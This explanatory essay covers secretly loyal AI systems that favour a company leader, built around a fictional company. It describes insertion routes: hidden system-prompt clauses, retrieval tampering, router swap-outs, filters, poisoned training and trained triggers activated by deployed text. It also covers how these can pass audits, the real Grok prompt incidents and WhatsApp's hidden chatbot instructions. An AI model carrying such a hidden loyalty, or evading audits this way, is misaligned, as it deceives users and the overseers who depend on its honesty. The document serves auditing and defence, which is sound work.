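# Hidden Loyalty to an AI Company's Leader: Insertion Through System Prompts, Routing and Filters Compared With Training

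## How a request becomes an answer, and where a leader's influence can enter

An AI chatbot answers questions using a language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. The company behind the chatbot controls how the model learns, as well as the instructions, documents and filters used with it. A leader of the company could use either kind of control for private advantage. Leader-serving behaviour is output or action that favours the interests of a company's leader without users or staff being told. An employee or auditor who suspects it has to find out where it comes from, because a hidden instruction and a retrained model call for different checks, even though their effects can look much the same to a reader.

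The question of hidden loyalty grew out of a larger one about how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They named three risk factors: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities for a few people. They wrote that a system with a hidden loyalty is like a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They thought the most likely beneficiary was an executive at a leading AI project. In their scenario, the executive has AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors, and perhaps eventually to military systems.

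In 2025 they thought that training a loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. They expected this difficulty to shrink as AI took over AI research, and warned that auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or too little access to its models and training data. By May 2026 the AI security researcher Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expected secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years.

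A chatbot that flatters its company's chief executive is much less serious than a coup, but the executive has the same position inside the company in both cases. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them.

### A fictional case

Holmgate is an invented company that sells a general-purpose assistant to the public and runs the same assistant for its staff. Its chief executive is Paul Dreyer.

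One spring, an employee on Holmgate's evaluation team asks the assistant to compare the safety records of several AI company leaders. It puts Dreyer first and leaves out a fine that a regulator imposed on Holmgate the year before. It writes a page of sharp criticism when she asks for the case against a rival chief executive's plans, but only two mild paragraphs when she makes the same request about Dreyer's. A colleague has used the internal assistant to summarise a staff survey, and the summary omits the complaints about Dreyer. Holmgate's published policies don't mention this behaviour, and nobody has told the evaluation team about a change.

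The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes three ways a loyalty might show. The model may promote the favoured person's interests. It may perform much better, or ignore its usual limits, when it believes a request comes from that person. Or it may think too highly of the person and trust their word too readily. The Holmgate staff have seen signs that the assistant's answers favour Dreyer and that a summary protects Dreyer's interests. Nobody has yet tested whether the assistant obeys Dreyer more readily than anyone else.

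It is also not known whether anyone intended any of it. According to the same essay, loyalty could be accidental, because a badly designed training signal could leave a model favouring the chief executive even though no one asked for that.

### The path of one request

Suppose a resident of a small town asks the Holmgate assistant whether the town should accept a data centre that Holmgate wants to build there. Several pieces of software handle the question before the resident sees a reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses OpenAI's products as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, similarly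 defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus everything else. The deployment layer consists of the parts of the system outside the model that shape an answer in use. The order of the steps varies between companies, but a typical request goes as follows.

**The company adds a system prompt.** This is a set of instructions placed before the user's message, usually without the user seeing it. It may set the assistant's tone, tell it the date or list the tools it can use. To serve the leader, someone could add a sentence that asks for a favourable account of Dreyer's projects or steers the assistant away from a particular criticism. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* (October 2025) lists Anthropic and xAI among the companies that publish their system prompts, but notes that an outsider cannot be sure the published text is the text in use.

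**The system retrieves documents** or search results and adds them to what the model reads. For the data-centre question, it might look up local news and planning records. If someone had arranged for the search to rank Dreyer's own articles above independent reporting, or to skip a critical engineering study, the model could summarise its material faithfully and still mislead the resident. In a related real case, the model itself sought a leader's opinion when xAI's Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats that episode as a possible case of accidental loyalty.

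A **router** is software that decides which model or model version answers a request. Companies have ordinary reasons to use one, such as sending easy questions to a cheaper model. A router set up to serve the leader would send questions about Dreyer, or questions from certain accounts, to a version with a different system prompt or different weights. Users would still see the same product name.

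**The model generates text.** The model has the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the resident's question as input. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine how it turns that input into a reply. If someone had trained a preference for Dreyer into the weights, the reply would favor Dreyer even if the prompt and the documents were neutral.

**A filter checks the output.** An output filter is a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories. It can block, replace or flag what the model writes, and is usually used to stop harmful content. If its categories also covered criticism of Dreyer, the resident might get a refusal or a milder second answer instead of the model's first one.

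An AI agent carries out tasks in many steps, repeating parts of this path. Each web page or file it opens becomes new input, so one distorted search result early on can affect everything that follows.

These points of control are partly independent. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes between behaviour trained into the weights, rules in the software that serves the model, and safeguards that the provider runs separately, such as a moderation classifier. An attacker who can alter only the weights cannot change that classifier, but a chief executive may have authority over all three. Finding no problem at one point therefore does not rule out problems at the others. Changes at two points can also work together. For example, training can prepare a model to respond to a phrase that later arrives in the system prompt or in a retrieved document.

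Courts have already had to decide which part of an AI system was responsible for what it wrote. Sun and colleagues describe the dispute over AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, in which a court convicted the developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers because components they had built around the underlying model had led it to produce the material.

### What training does to the weights

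A language model is a network of simple processing units in layers. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. In training, the model produces an output from an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

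Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller scale. Developers train an already trained model further on chosen examples, or reward it for outputs they want and penalise it for outputs they don't. They routinely do this for good reasons, such as turning a raw text predictor into a polite assistant or making a general model good at reading radiological images. The same report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. Changing the weights therefore doesn't have to be a huge or expensive project, though putting the changed model into a product that millions of people use is a separate step with its own approvals.

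During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. The version that answers the public is one of these copies, loaded onto the company's servers. Developers often continue fine-tuning after release, so the same model name may refer to different checkpoints over time. An auditor who examined the March checkpoint has not examined the one from May.

A prompt and a set of weights may produce the same sentence about Dreyer, but the prompt is easier to inspect because it is written in plain language. Anyone with access can read it and compare today's version with last week's. A careful author could still word an instruction blandly enough to hide its purpose, but reviewers would have the text to examine and argue about. A checkpoint contains long tables of numbers, and no single entry means "favour Dreyer". If the tendency exists, it arises from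 many weights acting together, and those weights also help the model with unrelated tasks. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with ordinary software, where developers write explicit instructions and security tools can flag a change to the code. A model learns its behaviour from data, and they say that someone who slips altered examples into that data may leave no obvious trace in the finished system.

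Investigators can still examine the weights. They can compare two checkpoints to see whether anything changed, question the model many times, or study its internal activity while it works. But none of these methods lets them read an instruction directly, as they could in a system prompt, so each leaves more room for doubt.

If someone deletes the sentence from the prompt, the model stops receiving the instruction, but a trained tendency stays with the checkpoint wherever the company loads it and whatever prompt the company uses.

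### What counts as a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, deliberately caused orientation in an AI system to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. Joe Kwon and colleagues, in their 2026 paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, give an executive at an AI company as one example of a principal. They distinguish secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a directive in a company's published description of how its model should behave. If Holmgate announced that its assistant would always present the company's leadership favourably, the loyalty would be overt, and customers, journalists and regulators could object to it.

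Kwon and colleagues also sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects behaviour. Action breadth is the range of actions the model may take to serve the loyalty, from one act specified in advance to whatever the model judges useful at the time.

If both the conditions and the action were narrow, the Holmgate assistant would omit one particular lawsuit whenever a user asked about Dreyer's legal history. If the conditions were broad but the action narrow, it would add one stock compliment to Dreyer to answers on every subject. If the conditions were narrow but the action broad, it might behave normally until a journalist asked about Holmgate, then decide for itself what to stress, omit or recommend. If both were broad, it would treat any task, such as a staff survey or a piece of code, as a possible chance to help Dreyer.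 Banerjee worries most about the broader kinds. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first loyalties that researchers deliberately trained for study, and these act only under narrow conditions.

An output filter alone can cover only part of this range, because it can do little more than block, replace or flag text. A system prompt can cover much more. Kwon argued in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* that a loyalty is harder to instil than a backdoor (a fixed response to a fixed trigger), because the model must learn who the principal is and what would help them. A reader objected that a capable model already knows this about any well-known person or organisation, and that an instruction in the prompt could put the knowledge to use without any training. Kwon accepted the point about knowledge but replied that the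 post was about poisoned training data, where the hard part is getting a model to adopt the goal and pursue it across new situations. Both can be right, and for the Holmgate team this means that varied, well-judged favouritism is not in itself a sign of retraining.

Authors disagree about where secret loyalty begins. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee excluded accidental misbehaviour, open loyalty, and models that merely become obedient when someone enters a password. In a footnote, Banerjee calls the last case a "weak form" of secret loyalty that is not dangerous enough to count. Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), distinguishes three threats: a model that always pursues a hidden goal, one that does so after a password, and one whose safeguards a password switches off. Davidson finds the third much less worrying than the other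 two, but keeps it on the list because an insider could use the unlocked model to build a real loyalty into its successors, and because it may be harder to defend against.

A loyalty that exists only in a prompt fits most of these definitions, though imperfectly. Kwon and colleagues define such loyalty by outputs and actions that serve a principal without disclosure, and a hidden instruction can produce those. Davidson writes of a model that someone has "fine-tuned or prompted to be secretly loyal". Banerjee's 2025 definition requires that the loyalty be difficult to uncover. A plain English instruction seems to meet that requirement only if access rules keep reasonable evaluators from seeing it, as they would if only Dreyer and two allies could open the system prompt. The word "model" fits less well, because under Sun and colleagues' definitions a loyalty that disappears with the prompt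 belongs to the system, and the model underneath may be sound.

If the Holmgate team finds a concealed instruction in the prompt, written to protect Dreyer, it has found a secret loyalty in the system but has not yet learned anything about the weights. The team might instead find a reward signal that happened to favour praise of the company, with no sign that anyone intended it. In that case, the assistant's behaviour still served the leader, but there was no secret loyalty.

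## Deciding which route to check first

The Holmgate team cannot check everything at once. Reading a system prompt takes an afternoon, while a proper study of the weights needs specialists and can take months. A sensible order depends on which route Dreyer, or someone acting for Dreyer, would have found easiest. That depends largely on how well the company guards the step between finishing a model and serving it to users.

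### Three levels of protection

Davidson sorts companies by which of three safeguards they have. A company on what Davidson calls Plan A has all three. It prevents swap-outs, so nobody can replace a widely used, audited model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. It audits the trained model, both by examining only its inputs and outputs (a black-box audit) and by studying its weights and internal activity (a white-box audit). It also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. A company on Plan B prevents swap-outs and runs audits but does not track its data, and a company on Plan C only runs audits.

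The data record matters because someone who wanted to train a loyalty into a model unnoticed would probably slip altered examples into its training data, which is known as data poisoning. Under Plan B, auditors have to recognise the loyalty in the finished model without seeing the data that produced it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* cites an experiment in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after they found the training data that had implanted it.

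Plan C, the swap-out, does not require poisoned training data. Poisoned data has to get past the company's filters and produce the intended tendency, which then has to last through the rest of training and pass the audit. A swap-out avoids all of this because the audit took place on a different model. The insider can prepare the replacement without disguising its training, provided nobody checks which model is deployed. Better auditing of the original model cannot help here, because users are no longer talking to that model.

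Davidson therefore treats Plan C as purely an information security problem and would give it only about 5% of additional research effort, compared with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A. The share is small because machine-learning research can do little about swap-outs, even though Davidson thinks the risk is highest on Plan C.

The argument is about audits of a checkpoint before release. Black-box tests sent through the live product reach whatever model is running, even if it has been swapped, and they might well expose a crude replacement. They would probably miss a replacement that answered only certain accounts or was in place only between two rounds of testing.

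### Where companies stood in 2026

Davidson suspects that frontier companies, the ones building the most capable models, are on Plan C, and outside researchers have given this some support. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee was not confident that these companies had the necessary monitoring, logging and security. Banerjee and Aarne described all four of the defences they examined as significantly underdeveloped. They recommended that companies have several people approve each model before it goes live, sign checkpoints cryptographically, and regularly compare the model being served with a reference copy. A company that did all this would be close to Plan B. But these are outsiders' judgements, and an inspection could prove them wrong about a particular company.

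The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's safety roadmap, which reports a working prototype that runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and this has already revealed one rare, harmless fault. The prototype's check would close part of the gap between Plan C and Plan B. But it is still a prototype at one company, and it verifies the weights but not the prompt, which Davidson's condition also covers.

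Insider threats have also received more attention. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, Anthropic's security must now protect against them, and the company recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation suggests that such protection is not yet common practice. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly Security Level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to withstand criminal groups and insider threats. This is a broad estimate of resistance to cyberattacks and doesn't show whether an executive could order a change to the live service.

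The audits may also be weaker than Davidson's scheme assumes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Those models were not loyal to a leader, so the result applies only loosely to hidden loyalty. Still, an auditor should assume that a swap-out was possible until the company shows otherwise, and should not take a clean audit as proof that the weights are sound.

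### Access that defenders control

Someone who deliberately inserts a loyalty has to act on the company's systems, for example by altering data, editing weights, giving an instruction or interfering with an audit. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that this gives defenders an advantage, because they control access to those systems. They can require several people to approve a change, and they can look for traces in logs, edit histories and differences between checkpoints. They can also deter insiders, who could lose their careers, their reputations and perhaps their freedom.

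Defenders have none of these advantages against an accidental loyalty, because nobody had to gain access to anything to create it. So even if the Holmgate team finds no sign of tampering, it cannot rule out an accident.

The argument is weakest when the suspect runs the company and can override those controls. The same essay concedes that an insider who knows how the audits work can keep adjusting a model until it passes. Deterrence also weakens if the investigators would report to the suspect. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" rules for the training pipeline, under which the system verifies everyone, including executives, each time they seek access.

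For each route, it is useful to ask whether Dreyer would have needed the agreement of someone whose job does not depend on Dreyer. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still make the important decisions about releasing models, but the people they list include chief executives, as well as chief scientists and safety committees.

### How plausible is each route?

In October 2025, Banerjee rated ten ways of creating a secretly loyal AI by plausibility, from low to very high, and described the ratings as "based on vibes". The ratings are useful mainly for the reasons behind them.

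Three of the ten concern the deployment layer. Banerjee rated a plain-text loyalty clause in the system prompt low. The insider would have to overwrite the prompt for a sizeable share of the company's systems, which may mean changing several files, because products often have their own prompts. The clause would have to stay in place while colleagues revised the text around it. The insider would also have to prevent anyone but allies from reading it and users from extracting it from the model. Banerjee rated a coded version high because colleagues could read the prompt without noticing anything, but the model would first need training to understand the code. Banerjee gave tampering with retrieval and other components a medium rating. In the retrieval example, a planted document triggers a trained response, so we can infer little from the rating about a search system that merely ranks Dreyer's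 articles first, which needs no training.

The other seven concern training:

- **Low:** poisoning the pre-training data, because it would take a large amount of data and later training might undo the effect. Corrupting the human raters who score a model's answers also came out low, since it would take a great deal of labour or leave a paper trail. So did tampering with automatically checked tasks, though here Banerjee simply wasn't sure how it would work.
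- **Medium:** training in a response to a trigger, and passing on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Both have worked for simple behaviour, but it is unclear whether they would work for a complex loyalty.
- **High:** altering the written principles that an AI grader uses to score the model during training.
- **Very high:** having AI research agents find a new method, a category that Banerjee also uses for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

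The low rating for plain text needs testing against real products. WhatsApp's help pages contained hidden notes for its support chatbot. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, Saltman (2026) found that these included an instruction not to refer people to a data protection regulator. Banerjee mentions a rogue employee who changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok.

These cases fit Banerjee's reasoning better than they fit the rating. People managed to put the text in place, and it later became public. But we only know about the instructions that became public, so we can't infer from these cases how many others remain hidden.

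Banerjee was also thinking of a loyalty serious enough to help someone seize power, and most colleagues who read such an instruction would object. An instruction to leave out a regulator's fine is much milder. Holmgate employees who saw it might take it for ordinary public relations, in which case Dreyer would not need to hide it. Dreyer could also restrict access to the prompt by citing confidentiality, which a junior engineer could not do.

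For the favouritism seen at Holmgate, the plain-text route is therefore among the likelier ones, whatever its rating for a coup.

### What each route offers an insider

The table compares the routes on six points. Entries marked "A" rest on argument, and those marked "M" rest on a measurement.

| | System prompt or retrieved text | Router or swap-out | Output filter | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
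| Speed | Fast: an edit to a file or search setting (A) | Fast once a second model or prompt exists (A) | Fast for a list of topics, slower if the classifier needs retraining (A) | Slow: data, training, testing and release (A) |
| People needed | One editor, plus readers who don't object (A) | Whoever can change the live service (A) | Whoever maintains the filter (A) | A few specialists, or one person with capable AI agents, plus release approval (A) |
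| Reach across products | Products that share the prompt or documents (A) | Anything from chosen accounts to every product behind the router (A) | Products that share the filter (A) | Every product that loads the checkpoint (A) |
| Sophistication | Varied, if the model follows the instruction well (A) | Whatever the second model or prompt can do (A) | Blocks, replaces or flags text (A) | Narrow loyalties (M); broad ones that choose their own moments (A) |
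| Reversibility | Delete the text (A) | Restore the setting or the audited model (A) | Restore the old filter (A) | Return to an earlier checkpoint (A); safety training can leave hidden behaviour in place (M) |
| Survival into the next model | Only if the company reuses the text (A) | Only if the company keeps the routing rule or builds on the swapped model (A) | Only if the company keeps the filter (A) | Simple preferences can pass through training data (M); a full loyalty might (A) |

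All the measurements concern training, which researchers can study on their own models. How many people it takes to change a prompt depends on a company's access rules, so the Holmgate team will have to find that out itself.

The main measurement relevant to sophistication comes from Lamerton and Roger, who fine-tuned models to favour a particular politician under a private condition and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that black-box audits with realistic access could not tell these models from normal ones. It is still an open question whether anyone can build broader loyalties with current methods. In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, Kwon expects a broad loyalty to need much more altered data than a simple trigger, for which 250 documents have been enough in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If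 so, anyone checking the data for a broad loyalty would have more to find.

Training is also riskier for the insider than a prompt, because the model may learn something broader than intended and favour Dreyer so openly that everyone notices. With a prompt, the insider can read a few answers and reword the prompt. Banerjee sees little evidence so far that this risk will hold back a determined insider, because trained loyalties have behaved as intended in two studies.

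The number of people needed to insert a hidden loyalty may fall. Banerjee expects an executive to give the technical work to an automated AI researcher instead of recruiting engineers. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside frontier companies. The executive would still have to tell the agent what to do, so Banerjee suggests monitoring the instructions that people give to agents.

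The main reason to choose training despite its cost is that the loyalty can survive into later models. Kwon describes an experiment in which a liking for the United Kingdom passed from one model to another through training data, even after filtering. Kwon also stresses that this is far from a model planning on someone's behalf. An executive who only wants better answers about a data centre this spring has little use for a loyalty that lasts for generations of models, and a prompt would be enough.

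### Combined routes

An insider can also combine the routes by training the model to have a response that stays dormant until text added at deployment triggers it. Banerjee and Aarne warn, for example, that someone could replace the system prompt with one that contains a backdoor's trigger.

Checking one layer alone could then give a false all-clear. One team might test the checkpoint without the phrase and see normal behaviour, while another read the prompt and saw only an odd but apparently harmless string of words. Both would honestly report that they had found nothing. White-box methods have the same weakness. Kwon notes that the internal signs of a triggered loyalty may appear only when the trigger is present. Davidson considers this kind of loyalty very hard for audits to catch.

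The combination also makes the insider's task harder, because it requires access to two parts of the system, often run by different teams, and discovering either one may lead auditors to the other. For example, an unexplained phrase in a prompt is a reason to test the weights with that phrase. Auditors should test the exact combination that users receive, with the same checkpoint, prompt and retrieved documents, as well as each part separately.

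### An order of checks for Holmgate

The team has seen mild favouritism in ordinary answers but no sign yet of a trigger or a long-term plan. It should start with the routes that were easiest to use and take the least effort to check.

1. **Find out who can change the live service alone, and save a copy of what is running now.** If one person can replace the model or the prompt without a second approval, Holmgate is on Plan C, and its earlier audits reveal little about today's assistant. The copy comes first because a prompt can disappear in seconds.

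2. **Read the system prompts and the retrieved documents.** The public and internal assistants may have separate prompts, so the team needs both, along with the documents behind the comparison of AI leaders and the survey summary. If the prompts differ and neither mentions Dreyer, a shared cause such as the weights becomes somewhat more likely.

3. **Confirm which model answered.** The team should check the router's rules and compare the served weights with the audited checkpoint. Otherwise it could spend months studying a model that never produced the suspicious answers.

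4. **Compare the model's first draft with the final reply.** A filter could explain why the criticism of Dreyer was so thin. It is a less natural explanation for a missing fine in an otherwise full answer, which is why this check comes fourth.

5. **Put the same questions to the checkpoint without Holmgate's prompt, documents or filter.** If the favouritism remains, the team should turn to the training records and then to white-box methods. The latest rounds of fine-tuning deserve attention first, because a loyalty added late has had less further training to wear it away. The team should look at the reward signals too, in case the cause was an accident.

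6. **Restore the deployed text piece by piece.** This tests for a combined route, and the team should do it even if the bare checkpoint behaved well.

Some findings would justify checking the weights sooner. If the favouritism has persisted through several rewrites of the prompt, the prompt is unlikely to be the cause. If Holmgate can prove which weights and which prompt it has been serving, Dreyer probably couldn't have used the quick routes, and training becomes the most likely explanation. Finding a sentence in the prompt that favours Dreyer is not a reason to skip the fifth and sixth checks, because someone who could change the prompt may also have been able to change the model.

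## Checking system prompts and retrieved text for hidden instructions

An evaluator can easily recognise an instruction in a system prompt if they have the right text. Companies usually keep their prompts in files, and an evaluator who asks to see the prompt will probably get the file. But the model receives a longer text that software assembles for each request, and an instruction can be added at any stage of the assembly.

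### Capturing the text the model received

The Holmgate employee should begin with a request that produced a suspicious answer, such as her comparison of AI leaders' safety records. The model may have received tool descriptions and notes saved from her earlier conversations, as well as the system prompt, the retrieved documents and her question. She needs a copy of all this text, made just before it entered the model. If Holmgate logs it, an engineer can look it up by the request's number. Otherwise, an engineer can turn on logging for one account, and she can ask the question again. A copy made this way is weaker evidence because somebody may have edited the prompt in the meantime. In both cases, the team should use requests that staff made, so that nobody has to read customers' private conversations.

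The file and the captured text often differ for innocent reasons. For example, xAI publishes Grok's prompts as Jinja2 templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of software projects. A template can contain gaps and conditions that software fills in or resolves when a request arrives, so the same file may produce different text for free and paying accounts. A reader of the file can see the gaps but not the words that will fill them.

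Software can also add text that is not in a product's main prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists xAI's published prompts, which include text that the company inserts before requests sent through its API, the interface that other companies' programs use. An auditor who read only the prompt for the Grok website would not know about this text.

Once she has the captured text, the employee should use a comparison program to find every difference from the version that Holmgate's reviewers approved. Many differences will be routine, such as the date or the user's language. For each of the others, she should ask who added it, when and why. She should also look at the raw characters, because some don't show on a screen. If a string of words has no apparent purpose, she should keep it for the later tests of the weights.

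She should read the approved text closely too, since Dreyer may have been one of the people who approved it. For each instruction, she can ask how it would affect an answer about Dreyer. Suppose the prompt tells the assistant to rely on official company sources for questions about Holmgate's history. If Holmgate's website doesn't mention the regulator's fine, that instruction could explain why the fine was missing in her comparison. She couldn't tell from the wording whether anyone had intended that result, because the instruction also looks like a sensible precaution against rumours.

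The team should next read the change history. Companies generally keep prompts in version control, software that stores each past version with its date and author. The team should start from before the favouritism began and look for edits that one person both wrote and approved, or that appeared and vanished within a day. The most worrying result would be captured text that matches no version in the history, because it would mean that the extra words had reached the model by a path the history doesn't cover, or that somebody had changed the live service directly.

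A clean capture shows only that one kind of request had no hidden instructions on the day it was tested. xAI's collection has separate prompts for Grok 4, the older Grok 3, a feature that explains posts on the social network X, and the bot that replies to users there. The Holmgate team should repeat the capture for each product, region and type of account. Some regional differences will have legal or commercial reasons, and the team can ask what those are. It should also use a few ordinary accounts that nobody would connect with it, in case its usual test accounts receive different text. It should repeat the captures at irregular times, because an instruction may be live for only a few hours.

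### The two changes to Grok's prompt in 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok 3, which xAI had released the week before, found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk leads xAI, so this is probably the closest public parallel to the suspicions at Holmgate. Latin Times (2025) reproduced a post by a user who had seen the sentence in the part of the prompt about search results. The instruction affected which sources Grok used, and someone who read only the finished answer would have had no reason to suspect that any had been left out.

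Users found the rule in two ways. eWeek reported that one user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when looking for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, and the list included the rule. According to MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025), others saw the rule after turning on a setting that displays Grok's reasoning before its answer.

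Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone, and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). xAI reversed the change "immediately" after users pointed it out, but an auditor would also want to know how long the instruction had been in place before anyone saw it.

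Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI had kept the prompts visible to users. That visibility did expose the sentence. But by Babuschkin's own account, one employee could change a widely used product's answers about the company's leader without a second person's approval, which put xAI on Plan C in Davidson's terms.

The second change came in the early hours of 14 May 2025. Grok began to bring up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. The replies were so out of place that users noticed them the same day, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the behaviour lasted several hours. xAI restored the previous prompt and blamed an "unauthorized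 modification" that violated its internal rules. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company had some kind of review process after February, but whoever made this change bypassed it.

The Decoder points out that Musk had repeatedly promoted claims of this kind. But xAI didn't disclose who made the change or how, so the case doesn't establish that the change was meant to please Musk.

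During the episode, Grok told some users that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" story as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns against relying on such replies, because language models often make things up, including about themselves. In February a similar reply turned out to be accurate, but people could be sure only after Babuschkin confirmed it. The Holmgate employee can ask the assistant for its instructions, but she should treat the reply as a lead and check it against the captured text.

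Both discoveries were partly luck. The May instruction was so clumsy that it spoiled answers about baseball, and in February Grok repeated its instructions to anyone who asked. A mildly worded instruction that affected only questions about one executive, in an assistant that refused to reveal its prompt, might have stayed in place much longer.

A model's answers can still change after someone finds and deletes a bad instruction. The Decoder reports that in tests in April, after the February change, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as fine-tuning, but an ordinary model update or a change in the search results could also explain it. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

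### What published prompts let outsiders check

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and the record of changes to them. It also promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI was regularly publishing the full prompts for its range of Grok products. Google DeepMind and Meta published no prompts for their most capable systems. SourcePulse still listed xAI's collection of prompts a year after xAI created it.

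When a company publishes its chatbot's system prompt, anyone can search it for the names of the company's leaders or for instructions about which sources to trust. If the chatbot's answers about a leader change, outsiders can check whether the published prompt changed too. They can also test whether the chatbot behaves as the prompt suggests, a test that Grok's May 2025 prompt would have failed within minutes.

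Publishing system prompts also helps employees. If Holmgate published its prompt, an engineer who found a different text on the live service would know something was wrong. Without a public version, the engineer might assume someone senior had approved the text, and would have to reveal a confidential document to show it to anyone outside the company.

The weakness of relying on published prompts is that the company decides what to publish and when. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies, xAI's explanation quoted a line from the prompt that described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and could not find it. He noted that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand and urged the company to automate the updates. The omission may not have been deliberate, since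 a line that is live for a few days can easily be missed between manual updates. But anyone who relied on the published version during those days would have been reading the wrong prompt.

Automatic updates would close that gap but leave others. A published template doesn't show the text that software inserts into it, and a published system prompt doesn't include the documents that a search adds later. A company could also publish the prompt that most users get and give certain accounts a different one.

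Outsiders sometimes try to get around this by persuading chatbots to reveal their prompts. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of these texts, includes versions for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. If an extracted prompt contains a sentence that is missing from the company's published version, the company should have to explain it. The model may have invented the sentence, but that is less likely if it appears word for word in many fresh conversations from different accounts. Even then, the outsider knows only what those accounts received. Proving that a server runs the published prompt for everyone requires evidence from the server itself, such as attestation.

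### Instructions inside WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026, Saltman found notes for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the code of public help pages, in blocks that browsers don't display. Reading a system prompt would not have revealed them. Saltman's company, Redact, sells software for deleting personal data, so it has an interest in the story. But The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) reports that WhatsApp confirmed the notes' purpose to WIRED.

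Redact read all 545 pages that the help centre linked to and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless. They clarified words that people confuse, directed questions to the right page or described paid plans, and a few helped protect users. For example, one told the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

Two instructions were different. The first concerned people who could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain how long they would have to wait for automatic deletion, and was instructed, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The second applied as soon as a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. After that, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user had brought them up.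 In its own privacy policy for Europe, WhatsApp tells users that they have the right to complain to a regulator.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. Saltman reports in an update that a spokesperson added that the company wanted its chatbots to give good advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That reasonably explains the second note, because a chatbot that misstates the law could harm a user and expose the company to a legal claim. It explains the first note less well, because telling a person who is locked out of an account that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and the company's published policy already tells users this.

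The bug explains how the public came to see the notes, but not why WhatsApp wrote them. All 102 blocks had disappeared from the pages by 18 October, but WhatsApp could still be supplying the same text to the chatbot in another way. Redact studied the text and not the chatbot's answers, so it is unknown whether the chatbot ever followed the two instructions.

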